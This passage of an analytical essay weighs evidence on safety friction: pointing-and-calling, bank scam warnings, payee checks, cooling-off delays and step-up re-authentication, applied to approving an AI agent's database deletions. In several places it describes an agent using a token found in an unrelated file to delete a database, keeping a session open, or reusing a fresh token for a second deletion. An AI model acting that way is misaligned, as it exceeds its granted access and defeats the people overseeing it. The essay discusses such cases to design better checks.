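Many workers stop doing the check or never start. The transport ministry admits that pointing and calling is hard to enforce and tends to become a formality. It suspects that workers don't notice the check preventing errors, because telling a red signal from a green one is easy and they rarely get it wrong. The railway institute responded by turning its experiments into a computer program so that staff could see their own error rates fall. In a 2016 staff survey at Kyoto University Hospital, respondents outside nursing were about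 half as likely to report that most staff did the check as to report that their unit recommended it. The gap was much smaller in nursing.

For a master's thesis, also at Osaka, Hamaguchi (2021) watched a building site in the city for a day. Workers used pointing and calling in none of the 70 observed tasks that called for it. In a survey there and at sites in Fukushima, every worker knew of the practice and about 70% had been trained in it. They gave embarrassment or bother as reasons for skipping it less often than they said that nobody around them did it, that they were in a hurry, or that the job was short.

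Hamaguchi then trained the workers and taught managers to praise those who did the check and scold those who did not. At the Osaka site, Hamaguchi returned about every two weeks to observe and coach. About six weeks after the training, workers there were doing the check around 90% of the time. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when Hamaguchi watched from the pavement outside, the rate was around 60%.

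The questionnaires showed no significant improvement in any group, so the praise and scolding may have achieved little. The observed rise is more impressive, but it comes from one site, where the person counting was also the coach. It suggests that regular attention from an outsider can quickly get workers to resume a check they had abandoned, but that some of the gain fades within weeks. It cannot show whether the workers who pointed were also looking.

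Software could take over some of this supervision. Whenever the developer enters the time of the last order, a program can check it and refuse to continue if it is wrong. But the developer could still copy the time without thinking about what it means, or have another program fetch it.

This evidence supports the view that friction can hold attention, but only for checks that make people report something they have to look up or read off the object. Critics are right that repetition and hurry can lead people to perform even a good check without paying attention. The tired participants in the hour-long watch are a reason to require such checks only for the few requests that could destroy something, rather than for all forty-one.

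## Do scam warnings and payee checks stop people who have been deceived?

Unlike a train driver who misreads a speed limit, a victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud is deliberately misled by a scammer, who may still be on the phone when the bank's warning appears.

That makes APP fraud a hard test for friction. The victim intends to send this amount to this account, so the payment is a mistake rather than a slip, and retyping the details would not catch it. A warning has to change what the victim believes when the scammer has already prepared an answer to it.

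### How fraudsters get people past a warning

*The Psychology of Scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews with 20 victims in the summer of 2022. Which? chose five victims each of impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams.

Ruth, 54, lost £9,000 to a caller who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. When she asked how she could know that he was not a fraudster, he listed her recent purchases. He then described each screen of the payment before it appeared. Just before the bank asked whether she was sure, he told her that a warning was coming and that they needed to override it. Each correct prediction probably made him sound more like a bank employee.

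A similar caller persuaded Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, to send £1,000 in instalments. He told her that the first payment would trigger a warning and that he would remove it for the next one. The warning did disappear, because the bank doesn't repeat it when a customer pays the same person again. Aliyah took this as a sign that he controlled her account. Critics of friction would normally approve of not repeating warnings, but here the fraudster took advantage of a rule that the customer didn't know about.

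Questions from a person can also fail to stop a deceived customer. Susan, 64, was looking after her seriously ill father when she got a message, apparently from her daughter, asking for money to repay a loan. She thinks the cashier at the bank asked whether the request was genuine, but she was sure then that it was. Bella, who lost £7,750 to a fake investment, left cryptocurrency out of her payment reference because the fraudster had told her to. This hid a clue that the payment was risky, so it could mislead the bank as well as the customer.

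Which? found that many of the victims were already exhausted or distracted when the fraudster contacted them. Once they had accepted the story, they were uncomfortable with contradictory information and tended to explain it away, much as the KLM captain did at Tenerife.

All 20 interviewees had lost money, so the interviews cannot show how often warnings stop people. Which? was also campaigning for banks to reimburse victims, which gave it a reason to stress how little victims could have done. Still, the accounts of coaching are specific, and banks describe it too. An executive at National Australia Bank, for example, says criminals coach customers on what to tell its staff.

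### A simulated bank app

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023), Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca tested whether a better-designed app would stop more people. They worked with the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which set Britain's open-banking standards and paid for the study. They recruited 15,888 British adults, and 8,958 completed all the tasks.

Each participant used a partly interactive copy of a bank app to deal with three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One, chosen at random, was fraudulent, and the evidence that came with it contained typical signs of a scam, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit.

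The researchers varied three features of the app, which gave eight versions, and assigned participants to them at random:

- **Targeting.** Some versions showed warnings like those that banks already used. Others asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the payment looked risky.
- **Behavioural warnings.** These drew on loss aversion, by stressing how much money the customer could lose, and on social norms.
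- **Buttons.** These let the customer cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard, with behavioural warnings | 18% | 51% |
| Standard, with buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard, with both | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted, with behavioural warnings | 22% | 67% |
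| Targeted, with buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Targeted, with both | 6% | 49% |

Behavioural warnings cut the share of people who paid the fraudster by 18%, while targeted warnings with buttons cut it by 81%. The buttons seem to account for most of the larger reduction, since they more than halved the share on their own, whereas targeting alone did not reduce fraud. Targeting did let more genuine payments through, presumably because fewer people saw warnings they did not need.

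A good safeguard should also distinguish fraudulent payments from genuine ones. The behavioural warnings did this poorly. They reduced fraudulent payments by about a fifth and genuine ones by about a tenth, so much of their effect may have been to make people nervous about payments in general. Targeted warnings with buttons cut genuine payments by 12%, but cut fraudulent ones by much more.

The behavioural warnings also lost their effect within three payments. When the fraudulent payment came first, they reduced the share of people who made it from 27% to 19%. When it came third, after two genuine payments, they made no difference. By then, people who saw only the standard warnings had become warier too, and 18% of them paid, so there was less fraud left to prevent. But the buttons, shown with standard warnings, cut fraud by a little over half wherever it came in the order. Combined with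 targeted warnings, they cut it from 27% to 5% when it came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third.

Three payments are far too few to show what people would do after three hundred. By then, they could find a prominent "Cancel" button as easy to ignore as the warning above it.

The type of scam also mattered. Behavioural warnings helped somewhat with the laptop but had no clear effect on the fake tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people feared the tax authority more than losing the money. However, with the laptop, people who saw targeted behavioural warnings were 8 percentage points more likely to pay the fraudster than those with the standard app. This may be chance, given so many comparisons, but it is not encouraging. The targeted version with buttons cut fraud by 81% to 85% in all three scenarios.

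### Why the buttons might have worked

Akesson and colleagues expected the buttons to help for two reasons. Some people distrust a request but feel unable to back out, and a visible exit makes backing out easier. "Save for later" also lets a customer who is being rushed by a fraudster delay the payment without refusing it. The buttons are a concrete version of the prompts to act that Axiom Economics recommended.

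Participants spent about seven minutes on each payment, with no significant difference between versions, so the results do not suggest that people simply took longer to think. However, the times varied so widely that the experiment could easily have missed an extra minute or two.

Alternatively, participants may have taken the buttons as a hint. The instructions had told them that some payments might not be legitimate, so a large "Cancel" button may have looked like the right answer. The fall in genuine payments fits this explanation. Even with the standard app, 83% of participants agreed that cancelling was easy.

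The payment rules show how suspicious the participants were. They earned half the value of each genuine payment they made and lost the full value of each one they cancelled. Paying a fraudster cost them the full amount, and cancelling a fraudulent payment cost nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Leaving aside a rule that nobody could finish below zero, the average result for each pound at stake was:

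paying: 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*

cancelling: −(1 − *p*)

Paying was the better choice whenever *p* was below 60%, yet people with the standard app refused 43% of the genuine payments. Only £1 of real money was at stake for every £1,000 in the survey, so some participants may not have cared. But real customers do not refuse two in five of their own bills, and people who start out this suspicious are probably easier to stop.

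Akesson and colleagues accept that the instructions may have exaggerated the loss of genuine payments. Even a much smaller loss would matter at a real bank, where fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and customers behaved as the participants did, the most effective version would prevent 180 frauds in a million payments but stop about 70,000 genuine payments, or nearly 400 for each fraud prevented. Many of those customers would presumably pay later, which the participants could not do. A bank could also show the buttons only for payments that look suspicious, but it would then rely on its software to spot them. In the study, both versions of the simulated software flagged every fraud, and the less accurate one also flagged some genuine payments.

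Many people dropped out, but this is unlikely to explain the differences in results, because the eight groups that finished were almost the same size and similar in age, income and banking habits.

A more serious limit is that nobody was deceiving the participants while they decided. They read a description and judged the evidence, with nobody on the phone and no relationship to protect. Ruth's caller, by contrast, talked her through the warning and could have told her which button to press. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who have doubts or are undecided, but much weaker evidence about people who are already convinced.

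The researchers chose a simulation because a trial in a live app might need many millions of payments to include enough fraud, and would miss any fraud that nobody reported. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered another simulated trial with colleagues at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to give 3,000 people a payment app that showed general tips on fraud, tips about the specific scam, a visual warning or nothing extra just before the confirmation step. The trial was due to end in May 2025, but its registry entry, last updated that January, contains no results. It was designed to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points, so it could only just detect an effect as small as that of the British behavioural warnings.

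*Financial fraud in developing countries* describes an online experiment in Kenya in which common advice on spotting scams did not help people tell scams from genuine messages. The advice made people too cautious, partly because official messages often contain the same supposed warning signs.

### Checking the name on the account

Confirmation of Payee gives customers a fact instead of advice. Customers enter the payee's name and account details, and before the payment goes out, the service tells them whether that name matches the one registered to the account.

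Payee checks are well suited to catching misdirected payments. If a customer mistypes a digit of their plumber's account number, the new number will probably belong to a stranger, and the name will not match. The check works because the customer knows whom they meant to pay, and the bank can compare that name with an independent record.

A payee check's effect on fraud depends on whether the fraudster has to lie about the account holder's name. Suppose a criminal intercepts a builder's invoice and replaces the account number. The customer enters the builder's name, but the account belongs to someone else, and the mismatch exposes the deception. A dishonest laptop seller, however, can give the true name on the account, and a match might even reassure the buyer.

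Akesson and colleagues distinguish scams that redirect a payment, such as false invoices and impersonation, from those in which the intended payee is the criminal. In figures published by the trade body UK Finance in 2020, the first group made up about 22% of cases but 65% of the money lost. The name check may therefore catch scams in the first group, where the average loss is higher, but it can do little about the second, which makes up most cases.

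Even in a redirection scam, the fraudster can prepare the victim for a name mismatch. A caller who can explain away a fraud warning can also invent a reason why a "safe account" is in a stranger's name, or tell the victim to enter that name so that the names match.

According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, the largest banking groups introduced the payee check from 2020, and it then covered about 90% of transactions on the two main payment systems. More firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024. British consumers still lost £460 million to APP fraud in 2023, so the check failed to stop a lot of fraud. Neither that total nor a fall in misdirected payments would show how much fraud it prevented.

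### What abandoned payments can show

In 2023, National Australia Bank (NAB) began showing customers a prompt in its app when a payment looked out of character, with a checklist to go through before sending the money. Over 15 weeks, according to NAB (2023), customers abandoned 12% of the payments that drew a prompt, worth about A$290,000 a day.

The later totals are much larger. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports A$48.5 million for November and December 2024, under a heading about preventing fraudulent transactions. NAB (2025) puts the total from October 2024 to March 2025 at more than A$195 million.

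NAB counts a payment as abandoned when the customer decides not to make it after asking questions or reviewing the details, whether or not the money would have gone to a scammer. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that the prompts are also meant to catch customers' own errors when they set up a new payee. Some of the abandoned payments probably had wrong account numbers, and others may have been genuine purchases that the customer reconsidered. The bank separately counts A$48 million that it stopped or recovered in the same six months.

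Some customers who abandoned a payment will also have paid later. A fraudster whose victim hesitates can suggest a smaller amount, another account or another bank, and the first payment would still count as abandoned. Other customers might have abandoned the payment even without a prompt. NAB doesn't compare its figures with those for similar customers who saw no prompt, so the figures don't show how many decisions the prompts changed.

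The totals are hard to interpret even as a trend. NAB called December the biggest month of 2024, with A$26 million in payments abandoned, so October's figure was at most that. That leaves at least A$120 million for January to March 2025, an average of at least A$40 million a month. The increase could reflect a surge in scams, more prompts or a change in how NAB counted.

The 12% figure still shows that a prompt on a suspicious payment stops some people but not most, though most of those who continued may have been right to do so. If even a small share of the money in abandoned payments was going to criminals, the prompts could be worth having, because a pause is only a small inconvenience for a genuine customer.

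### When banks have to pay for the fraud

In October 2024, Britain began to require banks and other payment firms to reimburse eligible victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The rule let firms design their own warnings but made them bear these losses when the warnings fail.

Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) fraud was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. The number of fraudulent payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 as small scams increased.

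The timing and the firms' own accounts suggest that the rule helped. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary reimbursement scheme said that the prospect of paying victims led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then lost about half as much as it had forecast.

Frontier Economics also points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. Among the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Those firms stood to lose the most under the new rule and had the most room to improve. But some of the fall would be likely even without the rule, because firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more typical rates in the next. Among the five firms with the lowest starting rates of outgoing fraud, the change ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise, and we would expect such increases if chance explained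 part of the pattern.

The evaluation cannot isolate the effect of warnings. Firms introduced more targeted warnings alongside better monitoring, payment holds, outside fraud-detection tools and specialist staff who phoned customers to talk them out of a scam. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics relied on interviews, surveys and differences between firms, and says it cannot be definitive about the size of the policy's effect.

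Some of the new controls did not involve the victim. Receiving firms now owed half of each reimbursement, so they had a reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. A firm that freezes such an account can stop a payment even if the sender is convinced it is genuine. Recovering the money afterwards is much harder. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable claims.

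The extra friction seems to have been tolerable. It fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, including cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers, suspected money mules and people who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, continued to grow. One provider of payments through other companies' apps thought extra approval screens might put customers off, but its overall completion rate was broadly stable over the one year it reported.

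Fraudsters may have moved to other payment routes. Losses to APP fraud through international payments, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. If the rule caused the entire increase, that increase would offset more than half of the £73 million saved. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and many of them already count towards the British total.

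The result also covers only the first year and only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so the result excludes many of the most thoroughly deceived victims.

Critics of friction are right about warnings that merely urge caution, which had a small effect in the simulation that disappeared by the third payment. Supporters have better evidence for warnings that come with an easy way to stop or postpone the payment, at least while the customer still has doubts. When a customer is as convinced as Ruth, the third view is the most persuasive, that the bank has to catch the fraud she cannot see by recognising the fraudster's account or refusing the payment.

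## Does a forced delay change decisions?

An hour's wait could have saved Ruth's £9,000 in two ways. She might have used the time to ring her bank and discover that nobody there had called her. Or she might have kept believing the caller while the bank worked out that the account she was paying belonged to a criminal.

Whether the wait comes before or after the decision also matters. It comes before the decision in the most careful experiments, but afterwards under most of the rules for banks, where the payment goes ahead unless somebody acts.

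### Time to think before choosing

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested whether a wait makes people less short-sighted. They paid 122 online workers $20 each for a session of about three hours that included the dull job of counting zeros in large tables. The workers chose how to divide the tables between two one-hour work periods. Postponing work usually increased it, so 40 tables in the first period might become 60 in the second. Finishing early did not shorten the session.

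The researchers varied when people learned about the options and when they chose:

| What happened | Average number of tables put in the first period (maximum 40) |
|---|---|
| Read the options and chose at once | 30.4 |
| Read the options, waited an hour, then chose | 35.4 |
| Waited an hour, then read the options and chose at once | 29.1 |
| Chose at once for work starting an hour later | 31.6 |

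An hour's wait made people more willing to get the job over with if they knew their options while they waited. People who waited without knowing them chose much like people who had not waited. A ten-minute countdown would therefore probably affect decisions more if the prompt showed facts about `customers-2` than if it only asked "Allow this action?"

Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison in a laboratory with 72 people, who could not use their phones or talk to anyone, and found a similar effect. They also gave the participants trick questions that tend to catch people who answer on instinct. Nobody had seen these questions before the wait, and the people who waited scored no better, with 2.00 correct out of three against 1.97. The people who waited therefore seem to have thought about the particular choice in front of them. The wait did not make them more careful in general, although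 a simple version of the argument about System 1 and System 2 might predict that it would.

The third study took place in a grocery shop in Bukavu, Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each of 258 customers received a coupon worth one bag of flour on the first day they could use it, and one more bag for each day they kept it after that, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon immediately, 25% took a single bag on the first day, compared with 9% of those who had to wait overnight before they could use it.

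The wait prevented many of the hastiest choices but did not leave customers with more flour overall. The paper also reports that, among customers who held out past the first day, those who had faced the wait cashed in 0.73 days sooner than the others, mostly for four bags rather than five. Even if everyone who held out in the other group had collected all five, the customers who had to wait would have averaged no more flour.

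All three studies concerned impatience, and people could work out the better choice from what they already knew. They were more like the developer who is desperate to free disk space than the one who wrongly believes that `customers-2` is unused. Time to reflect also does not affect every kind of choice. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2018) in which it changed neither how people shared money nor how they behaved in a cheating game. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait needs to be and whether it loses its effect with repeated use, which matters a great deal to an approver who may face a delay every day.

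### What people do with the time

A timer measures only how long somebody has waited. *Who Thinks First?*, the study of "productive friction", compared a plain wait with a requirement to do some work. Its 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day week and then, without help, judged eight AI-written passages on the same subject, half of which contained an error.

In the version called Engage-to-Unlock, an AI assistant discussed the essay but wrote none of it until the participant's draft contained a position and a supporting claim. Each person in a second group got the same writing help after waiting as long as someone in the first group had, regardless of what they had written. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI.

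Of the 60 people who got writing help from the timer, only 22 had written enough to earn it under the other rule, and 16 had not written a word. But the people who had to engage first did not judge the passages more accurately:

| When the AI would write text | Time spent judging passages | Errors found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 22.2 minutes | 38% |
| After a set time | 20.3 minutes | 45% |
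| After the participant had engaged | 17.4 minutes | 44% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. The people who engaged first judged the passages significantly faster than either other group, perhaps because they already understood the material, but their whole sessions took about as long as everyone else's. *Who Thinks First?* therefore gives only a possible time saving as a reason to replace a countdown with a task, such as looking up the last order in `customers-2`. The comparison with the timer is also imperfect because the researchers recruited the timer group separately and a fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting their scheduled help.

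A wait can make people think better of the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 people used an assistant that began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how they worked, but those who waited only two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Participants often took a longer pause as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A developer who has to wait for a deletion request to appear may likewise assume that the agent has been checking its work.

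### Time to change one's mind afterwards

In 1968, the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of certain loans secured on a home three days before the borrower signed. The final law, the Truth in Lending Act, instead gave borrowers three days after signing to cancel. Sovern (2014) notes in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that the official report on the bill gave no reason for the change.

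Hundreds of American laws now give buyers a cooling-off period of this kind for purchases such as gym memberships and home improvements. In 2010, Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses to ask how often buyers used it. Only 200 answered, mostly building contractors, and 155 of those gave buyers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of these, 35% said no buyer ever cancelled within the three days, and nearly three-quarters put the cancellation rate at 2% or less.

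In a 1981 survey for the Federal Trade Commission that Sovern describes, none of the more than 1,400 consumers reported having used the right to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. Perhaps most buyers were happy with what they had bought. Few had been unhappy within the three days allowed for cancelling, but 82% had not received the goods by then, so they had very little new information to consider. Similarly, a grace period would give the developer little new information if it ended before anybody opened a report that needs the deleted database.

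Reminders seem to help. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of sellers who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. One seller said the firm avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways, so the spoken reminder may not account for the whole gap. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* reports that customers who were offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was subjectively better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

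This suggests that software should ask again before it completes a delayed deletion. Before permanently deleting `customers-2`, it could show what has stopped working since `customers-2` went offline, and go ahead only if somebody says yes.

Sovern concludes that cooling-off periods may give consumers only illusory protection. In Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he said another possible explanation is that sellers offer better deals because buyers can back out, in which case the right could help people who never use it. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. Keeping a deleted database for two more days is usually cheap too, so a grace period can be worth having even if people seldom use it.

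Some delays after a decision can work without the person cancelling anything, because they withhold the thing itself. Many American states make people wait up to 14 days between buying a gun and receiving it, so a buyer's anger can pass before they have the gun. Imas and colleagues cite Luca and colleagues (2017), who found that these waits reduced gun homicides by as much as 17%. States did not adopt the waits at random, so other differences between them could explain part of that figure. Still, the stakes are far higher than in the experiments with flour and tables of zeros.

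### Time for somebody else to step in

A delay can be useful to a bank even if the customer never changes their mind about paying. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), which surveys rules in several countries, the money stays in the payer's account during the hold. The bank must tell the customer about the hold and explain the reason for it, and it can use the time to contact the receiving bank or the police.

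The power took effect in the same month as compulsory reimbursement for victims, so the fall in fraud that Frontier Economics measured over the following year cannot show how much the holds contributed.

In Singapore, certain risky steps trigger a wait whether or not anything looks suspicious. According to the Reserve Bank of India, the cooling-off period there lasts at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or first sends money to a new payee. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. A thief who has just taken over an account must therefore keep control of it for half a day without the owner noticing.

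Singapore has gone further for victims who refuse to stop. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, police who reasonably believe that a person is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict the person's accounts. The government presented this as a last resort for when persuasion has failed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. The victim can ask for access to money for living expenses and appeal to the commissioner of police.

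These orders block payments even if the victim still wants to make them, and a month without payments may give relatives and officers time to change the victim's mind. The orders also let the police override an adult's decision about their own money, which is a serious harm if the police are wrong. No published study seems to isolate the effect of either Singaporean measure on losses. The Reserve Bank of India's survey describes how the foreign rules work but gives no figures on how much fraud they prevent.

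### India's proposed hour

India came close to imposing a much broader delay. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed that the payer's bank hold account-to-account payments of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100) for an hour. The bank would set the money aside at once, and the customer could cancel for any reason within the hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the customer to confirm again. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

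The proposal was a response to a rise in reported fraud from ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to ₹229 billion in 2025. Payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so a threshold at that amount would have exempted most small payments while still covering almost all of the loss. A threshold of ₹50,000 would have delayed fewer payments and still covered nearly 92% of the loss.

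Those percentages measure how much fraud the delay would have applied to, not how much it would have stopped. The Reserve Bank argued that a lag "breaks the fraudster's psychological control", but presented no test of this. A caller who can prepare a victim for a warning can also prepare them for an hour's wait and stay on the line until it ends. In India's "digital arrest" scams, criminals posing as police officers keep victims on video calls for hours or even days.

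The proposal also required the bank to send the money if a customer still wanted to pay after hearing its suspicions. Customers could skip the one-hour delay by whitelisting an urgent payment or a particular payee, and the Reserve Bank listed as a drawback that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this. A one-day wait before a new payee joined the whitelist would prevent some of this. But an exemption for a single urgent payment has to work immediately to be useful, so fraudsters could still exploit it by convincing victims that a payment is urgent.

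Delaying every payment above the threshold also holds up many honest ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these payments is fraudulent and that a one-hour delay stops a fifth of the frauds. Banks would then delay 5,000 payments for each fraud they stopped. If they held only suspicious payments, of which one in ten was fraudulent, and again stopped a fifth of the frauds, they would hold 50 for each fraud stopped. At 72 hours each, those 50 holds could add up to 3,600 hours of waiting, not much less than the 5,000 hours from the general delay. A three-day hold is also far more likely than a one-hour delay to make somebody lose a flat or leave a supplier unpaid. However, the general delay covers frauds that the bank's software fails to recognise.

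In November, the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the one-hour delay. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) cites reports that the bank had dropped the mandatory cooling period. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) lists the draft's measures: spending limits set by customers, a "Stop Switch" that blocks all outgoing payments, and approval of large transfers by a person the customer trusts. That person would have an hour to approve a transfer, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. The rules would apply from July 2027, according to Mithun MK's *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud*, so there are no results yet.

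With this change, the person who has an hour to consider the payment is not on the phone to the fraudster. But a genuine payment can fail if that person, an aunt for example, has left her phone in another room.

### Apple's hour

Apple uses an hour's delay against thieves who watch somebody enter their iPhone passcode and then steal the phone. A thief with the passcode could once change the owner's Apple account password, turn off the service that locates the phone and lock the owner out. Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection in January 2024 to prevent this. When the feature is on and the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone making these changes must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan.

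The owner can use that hour to mark the phone as lost from another device, which locks it. The delay mainly guards against a thief who gets past the first scan, for example by forcing the owner to look at the phone. Such a thief would have to keep the owner nearby for an hour to pass the second scan. There seem to be no public figures on how often the delay has stopped a thief, so the case for it rests on its design.

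That design avoids much of the inconvenience of India's proposal, because people often need to send money quickly but rarely need to change an account password within the hour while away from home. Turning the feature off away from familiar places also takes an hour, so no one can skip the delay by disabling it first. Similarly, under India's April proposal, vulnerable customers could opt out of the trusted-person check, but only 24 hours after they asked. Such waits cause little inconvenience because they apply to occasional changes of settings instead of everyday payments.

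For agents, the closest equivalent would be a delay on permanently erasing data, deleting backups and shortening the delay itself. The company could still take `customers-2` offline at once, but an agent, or a thief with the developer's login, could not remove the delay and then immediately erase the data. Someone other than the developer would need to be notified of the request, or the delay might end before the company learned of it.

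There is good evidence that a wait can curb impatience when people already have the relevant facts, but little evidence that it corrects a false belief. Consumers tend not to use their cooling-off rights, which suggests that many people will let the time run out. The stronger argument for a delay after approval is therefore that it can protect people who aren't paying attention, provided that somebody else is watching and can stop the action. For payments and phones, that argument is based more on how the safeguards work than on measured results.

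## What does re-authentication before a sensitive operation prove?

A thief can wait out a delay, so Apple requires a second face or fingerprint scan after its one-hour wait. Step-up authentication also requires fresh proof of identity, but without the wait.

A familiar example is sudo, a program on Linux and macOS that runs a command with an administrator's powers. It normally asks for the user's own password first, even though they have already logged in. For the next few minutes, further sudo commands from the same terminal window usually run without a password.

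### How a service asks for fresh proof

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that gives software an access token, a kind of digital pass, so that it can act for a user without holding their password. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out how a service can refuse a valid token and ask for better proof. If the developer's cloud host followed their standard, deleting `customers-2` would go like this:

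1. The agent sends the deletion request with a token from the developer's sign-in that morning.
2. The host finds that the sign-in was too long ago, or used too weak a method, for this operation. It refuses the request and states what it requires, such as a sign-in within the last five minutes or the use of a security key.
3. The agent's software opens a sign-in page for the developer and passes on those requirements.
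4. The developer proves their identity, and the sign-in server issues a new token that records when and how they did so.
5. The agent repeats the request with the new token.
6. The host checks the record and deletes the database.

Under the standard, the host decides which operations need re-authentication. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of an online shop that wants stronger proof for purchases above a threshold the shop determines itself.

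The new token records when the person last signed in, and software renewing the token does not change that time. Otherwise, a program that renewed its token all night would appear to have a user present. *Session Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise tells services not to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left.

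Single sign-on, in which staff use one central account for many services, can hide the same problem. To re-authenticate a user, a service sends them back to the central sign-in server. If the user's session on that server is still open, the server may confirm their identity again without requiring new proof. NIST therefore makes the service responsible for deciding whether the re-authentication met its requirements.

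Ordinary limits on how long a session lasts are a poor substitute for a check at the moment of deletion. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the user must sign in again | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Time allowed without activity | No limit required | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Deliberate act by the user, such as pressing a button on a key | Not required | Recommended | Required |
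| Secret key that cannot leave the device | Not required | Not required | Required |

Even at the highest level, a sign-in can be almost 12 hours old. The inactivity limit may not help while an agent is working, because any activity resets it. If the service can't tell the agent's requests from the developer's, the agent could keep the session open while the developer is at lunch.

If the host had required a recent sign-in, it might have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, because the token that the agent found in an unrelated file presumably carried no record of one. The same requirement would also have blocked a legitimate script that clears old backups overnight, so companies would need another arrangement for unattended jobs.

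### Presence without judgement

Re-authentication shows the host that somebody used an authorised person's password, phone or key, either just now or within the last few minutes. If the check works, that somebody was the authorised person. A password is the weakest evidence of this, since anyone who knows it can enter it. A fingerprint that unlocks a key on the developer's own phone is much better.

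A fingerprint scan does not show whether the person understood the request. A developer who wrongly believes that `customers-2` is unused will pass it as easily as one who has checked. Clinicians who typed a patient's initials had to think about the patient, but scanning a finger requires no knowledge of the database and is the same for every request. By Raskin's reasoning, people should soon do it automatically as part of giving the command.

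A recent sign-in may not show which action the person approved. In one of Bertocci and Campbell's examples, the new token is valid for almost 47 minutes and covers purchases in general. A host that accepts any sign-in from the last five minutes could accept several deletions in that time. The developer might scan a finger to delete `customers-1`, and the agent could then use the same token to delete `customers-2`. Sudo leaves a similar gap because it doesn't ask for the password again for a few minutes. A service can require tokens that work for only one request, but Bertocci and Campbell point out that this leads to frequent prompts.

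### Linking the proof to one payment

European law closes this gap for online payments. It generally requires strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, it adds a requirement called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, sets out how this works:

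- The customer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to both.
- The bank may accept the code only for that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one cancels the code.

Suppose a customer approves €80 for a plumber, and malicious software then replaces the plumber's account with a criminal's. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank rejects it. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen. Otherwise, the software could display the plumber's name while obtaining a code for the criminal's account.

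The protection is weaker for a batch of payments, because the code must match the total and the list of payees, but the rule does not expressly require it to match the amount each payee gets. An approver who accepts thirty of an agent's database deletions at once would face a similar problem if the proof covered only the number of databases and not their names.

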